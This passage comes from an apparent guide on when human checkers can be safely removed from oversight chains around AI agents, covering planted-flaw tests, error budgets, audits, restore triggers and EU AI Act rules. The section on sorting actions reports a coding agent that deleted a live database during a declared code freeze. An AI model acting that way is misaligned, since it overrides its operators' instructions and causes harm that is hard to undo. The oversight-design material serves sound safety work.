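| L4, full autonomy | The agent; people hear afterwards, if at all | Little harm, fast automatic undo, an independent check and little exposure to attackers | Running tests on an isolated copy of the system |
| L3, bounded autonomy | The agent, within limits a person has set; a person can stop it and audits a sample | Easy to undo or to check independently, and too fast for human review; or only one L4 condition missing | Blocking a suspicious login for ten minutes |
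| L2, approved autonomy | The agent, after a person approves each action | Serious harm or hard to undo, with enough time for review | Changing the code that calculates refunds |
| L1, advice | A person, using the agent's suggestion | No good independent check, and either serious harm or exposure to attackers | Judging odd payments that a fraudster may have disguised |
| L0, manual | A person | No condition given | Phoning a customer about a disputed charge |

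Some decisions stay with people at every level, including changing the requirements, widening an agent's limits, replacing a model and disabling a control. Removing a checker seems to count as disabling a control, so an agent that manages its own workflow shouldn't be able to drop a reviewer to save time.

Ghanem's scheme is a proposal that has not been tested in an experiment, and it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as serious harm. A manager who wants to remove a checker could define "serious" in a way that allows it. The scheme also treats an action with one human approver the same as an action with two. The payments company can use it to establish that refund code needs a human approval, but not to decide whether the code also needs the second engineer's.

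### The seven steps

| Step | Existing practice | Still uncertain for AI oversight chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List everything the checker does | Scenario exercises in chemical plants and cockpits | How to value work other than catching flaws |
| 2. Sort actions by severity and reversibility | Hazard assessment; Ghanem's recent proposal | Where to draw the lines |
| 3. Measure marginal catch | Planted faults in research | Whether planted flaws resemble the agent's real ones |
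| 4. Set the acceptance test and total budget in advance | Non-inferiority trials; US nuclear rules on cumulative risk | How large the budget should be |
| 5. Remove the checker for one class of action | Transition phases in chemical plants | Whether the result holds for the next class |
| 6. Audit a sample | Ordinary quality control | How large the sample should be |
| 7. Restore the checker if a stated trigger is met | Reversing unsafe staffing changes in chemical plants | Which triggers give enough warning |

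### Describing the job and sorting the actions

The company can start with what the second engineer did in past incidents, then try situations that haven't happened yet. Brabazon and Conlin recommend covering the worst accidents, incidents that would grow if nobody stepped in, and smaller ones that create a lot of work at once. For the payments company, one scenario might be a release that starts charging customers twice at six o'clock on a Friday, while the first engineer is on holiday. The company would then work out who would notice, who has the access to reverse the release, and how long it would take.

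The people who do the job now should answer the procedure's questions. At the chemical sites, people who had been control room operators only a few years earlier felt too far from the work to complete the decision trees.

A checker may also have duties that matter only to an auditor. Gaube and colleagues describe a compliance layer of oversight, in which someone ensures that the organisation meets its legal and contractual obligations. If a bank or regulator relies on the second engineer's signature as a record, someone else will have to provide it.

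When sorting actions, the company should test whether it can undo each one. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared code freeze. Ghanem notes that the affected company recovered the data from a snapshot, so a working backup limited the damage after the instruction to leave the system alone had failed. Even a perfect backup restores only the software. If a faulty release charges a customer twice and their rent payment bounces as a result, reversing the release won't fix the bounced payment.

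### Fixing the test before seeing the results

The company then measures the second engineer's marginal catch separately for each class of action, using enough planted flaws to support its claim. Before anyone sees the results, it should write down the largest worsening it will accept, the total budget, what counts as a serious flaw, who will mark the results, and what would lead it to reinstate the engineer. Otherwise, a manager who sees a 31% rise in escapes can then set the acceptable limit at 40%.

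Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to decide small claims. The agent gets about 100 claims a year wrong, and the original oversight chain lets 10 of those errors escape. The insurer decides that no single removal may raise escapes by more than 40% over the chain just before it, and that all removals together may add no more than five escapes a year, bringing the yearly total to at most 15.

| Chain | Escapes a year | Rise from previous chain | 40% limit | Rise from original chain | Budget of 15 |
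|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | | | | |
| After one removal | 13 | 30% | Pass | 30% | Pass |
| After two removals (proposed) | 17 | 31% | Pass | 70% | Fail |

The second removal passes the same test as the first, by almost the same margin, but the insurer refuses it because it would put the total number of escapes two over the budget.

If full removal is refused, it may still be possible to remove the checker for some cases. Suppose three of the four extra escapes would come from claims above $5,000. The insurer could keep the checker for those claims and remove it for smaller ones, which would bring the expected total to 14.

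### How uncertain counts change the decision

The example so far treats 10, 13 and 17 as exact. If each is a count from a single year, chance could easily explain the differences between them. If a chain's true rate were 15 escapes a year, exactly the budget, the insurer would count 17 or more in about one year in three, and 13 or fewer slightly more often. The insurer may therefore have refused a removal that was within the budget and accepted one that was over it.

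The insurer could demand 95% confidence that the true rate is below 15 escapes a year, but a chain could then pass on one year's data only if it had eight escapes or fewer. The original chain had 10, so it would fail. If the true rate after the first removal is 13, the insurer would need about eleven years of data to be that confident.

The insurer can get an answer faster by planting flaws in claims. Suppose every checker separately reviews the same 1,000 flawed claims. The original chain misses 100, the chain without the first person misses 130, and the chain without either person misses 170. Because the claims are the same for every checker, the insurer can identify which additional ones each removal would let through.

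| Checkers removed | Extra escapes per 100 flaws | 95% range | Allowed by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | about 2 to 4.3 | 5 |
| Two | 7 | about 5.5 to 8.8 | 5 |

Both decisions are now clear, because the first removal is within the budget of five even at the top of its range, and the two removals together exceed it even at the bottom of theirs. With 400 planted flaws and the same proportions, both ranges would include five, so neither decision would be clear. The compromise that keeps the checker for large claims would need a bigger test, because it adds four escapes per 100 flaws and its range reaches about 5.4 even with 1,000 planted flaws.

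These ranges account only for sampling error, not for the risk that the planted claims were easier than real ones or that the remaining people will work differently after the removal. The insurer also has to redo the calculations if the agent starts making more mistakes.

If the insurer can't reduce the uncertainty, the decision should depend on how much harm an escape would do. For small overpayments that the insurer can correct, the best estimate is probably good enough. If an escape could mean refusing someone urgent medical treatment, the insurer should keep the checker until the whole range is within the budget.

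### Removing one check at a time

Brabazon and Conlin advise companies to make one change at a time. A plant that installs better alarm software to make up for a smaller shift should first run the software with the full shift, and cut staff only once it knows the software works. The payments company should likewise run a new AI reviewer alongside the second engineer before removing the engineer. If it makes both changes on the same day and escapes rise, it won't know whether the cause is a bad reviewer or the loss of a good engineer.

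The company should also leave time between removals, because flaws can take months to surface and each removal changes what the remaining checkers add. If it removes two people in the same month and escapes then rise, the only safe response is to bring both back. A reasonable gap is the time most serious flaws take to appear or the time needed for a useful audit, whichever is longer.

### What an audit can detect

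After a removal, someone should recheck a random sample of the work that the remaining checkers passed. The sample has to be random because an audit of only the risky-looking cases would miss those the company had wrongly sorted as low-risk.

Suppose the insurer rechecks 10% of its decisions after the first removal, and the auditor never misses a flaw. With 13 escapes a year, the auditor will find one or two. That is too few to distinguish 13 escapes from 17, so the audit won't confirm that the insurer is within its budget.

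The audit can still detect a large rise in escapes. Suppose the insurer will restore the checker if the audit finds two or more escapes in a quarter. If a bad update raises escapes to 100 a year, the audit has about a 71% chance of reaching that trigger in the first quarter and a 92% chance within two. If escapes stay at 13 a year, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% each quarter. Lowering the trigger to one escape would detect a rise faster, but it would also cause false alarms in more than 25% of quarters.

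The company needs other triggers for problems that an audit would find too late. One serious flaw getting through should be enough if it is the kind the removed person used to catch. So should a drop in the remaining checkers' catch rate on planted flaws, or review times too short for anyone to have read the work. Ghanem recommends comparing how often reviewers override the AI with how often the AI is known to be wrong. If the AI reviewer makes mistakes and the first engineer never disagrees with it, the engineer probably isn't reviewing. The company needs to take new measurements when the model changes, even if no trigger has been reached.

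### Keeping people who can come back

A trigger is useless if nobody can still do the job. Reviewing skills may fade without practice, and the engineer may have changed teams or left. In the chemical method, one rung of the training ladder requires anyone who covers for a control room operator to spend a minimum time in the control room each month. A software company could set a similar minimum for engineers on standby.

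The audit can provide that practice. If the second engineer rechecks 10% of releases instead of approving all of them, the company gets its sample and keeps someone who knows the code. An audit is easier than approving releases under time pressure, so the company should also rehearse bringing the reviewer back. Ghanem suggests logging how long it takes to halt a system in an exercise, and the company could log the time this rehearsal takes too.

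The company should restore the checker automatically when the trigger is met. If restoring it requires a meeting, the manager who has already spent the savings will have a reason to explain the result away. The company can investigate and remove the checker again later. If no trained reviewer is available, the company should pause that class of change.

### Who should decide

The manager who gains from removing a checker knows the cost and the workload, but shouldn't choose the test, mark the results and make the decision. Brabazon and Conlin recommend that the person who leads a staffing assessment be independent of the operating team and its managers, and that outsiders with relevant experience review the result. Ghanem wants the person who accepts the remaining risk to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models.

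Those rules don't cover every conflict of interest. A finance director is independent of the engineering team but may gain more than anyone from a smaller payroll. An engineer whose checking job is at stake may search unusually hard for the planted flaws or exaggerate what would go wrong. The company needs evidence from both, but someone whose budget and job don't depend on the decision needs to make it.

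A small company may not have such a person. The head of customer support would be a sensible choice there, because support staff deal with the double charges that get through. For changes that could cause serious harm, an outside reviewer is worth the fee. Whoever decides should sign a short record of the evidence, the budget used and the trigger, so that the next manager can't treat the shorter chain as the original.

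### Legal minimums

Before measuring anything, a company should find out whether it is allowed to remove the checker. Some laws require a minimum number of people, whatever the catch rate. For example, a US rule requires a crew of two on most trains.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a list of people banned from a stadium. Under Article 14(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second AI model can't replace either person, however accurate it is.

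Police, migration, border and asylum authorities may be exempt from the two-person check, but only where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act's explanatory text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the system's operator.

The rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

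Meeting a legal minimum of two checkers doesn't guarantee a useful check, because both people could confirm every match at a glance, much as the Sydney nurses' double-checks were hardly ever independent. An organisation that has to keep both people should still measure what each one catches and use the results to improve their work.

Article 14(5) doesn't cover the payments company's code releases, but the company's contracts or financial regulations might still require human approval. The company should check both before it plants any flaws.

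### When the procedure costs more than the checker

This procedure could easily cost a company more than it saves. Brabazon and Conlin estimated about 45 minutes of group discussion for each scenario and an hour for each ladder. With fifteen scenarios, ten ladders and eight people, that comes to about 170 hours of staff time, not counting preparation or writing up. That may be reasonable for a chemical plant, but it would be excessive for deciding who approves changes to a website's colours.

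The payments company could do much less. Suppose the second sign-off costs $25,000 a year. Having four people discuss three scenarios costs about $1,000. An engineer then writes 60 serious flaws at $100 each, and both engineers review every flaw at $50 per review. The writing and reviewing together cost $12,000. Auditing 10% of releases costs $2,500 a year.

| | Saving after costs |
|---|---|
| First year | $9,500 |
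| Later year with no new test | $22,500 |
| Later year with one full test | $10,500 |
| Later year with two full tests | –$1,500 |

Whether the removal saves money therefore depends on how many new tests the company has to run. If only the AI reviewer has changed, the company can cheaply run the new version on the saved flaws and compare the results with what the engineers caught. If the coding agent has changed, it may make new kinds of mistakes, and the company will need new flaws and more of the engineers' time. A company that replaces its agent every few months might save money by keeping the second engineer.

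This reduced test has limited power. If the second engineer adds no catches in 60 flaws, the company can conclude only that the engineer's marginal catch is probably below 5%. Measuring it as precisely as the insurer did, with 1,000 flaws, would cost $200,000 at the same prices.

For minor, reversible changes, the company can skip most of the measurement and watch a random sample. For dangerous changes where removing the checker would save little, it should usually keep the checker, because difficulty in proving a removal safe is no reason to assume it is. The full procedure is most useful when the possible harm is serious and the volume of work is large enough to make the saving substantial.

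Some of the spending is worthwhile even if the company keeps every checker, because a company that has never planted a flaw doesn't know how well its chain works. If the test shows that the second engineer misses nearly everything, the company has been paying $25,000 a year for almost no protection, and it can fix the job or stop paying for it.
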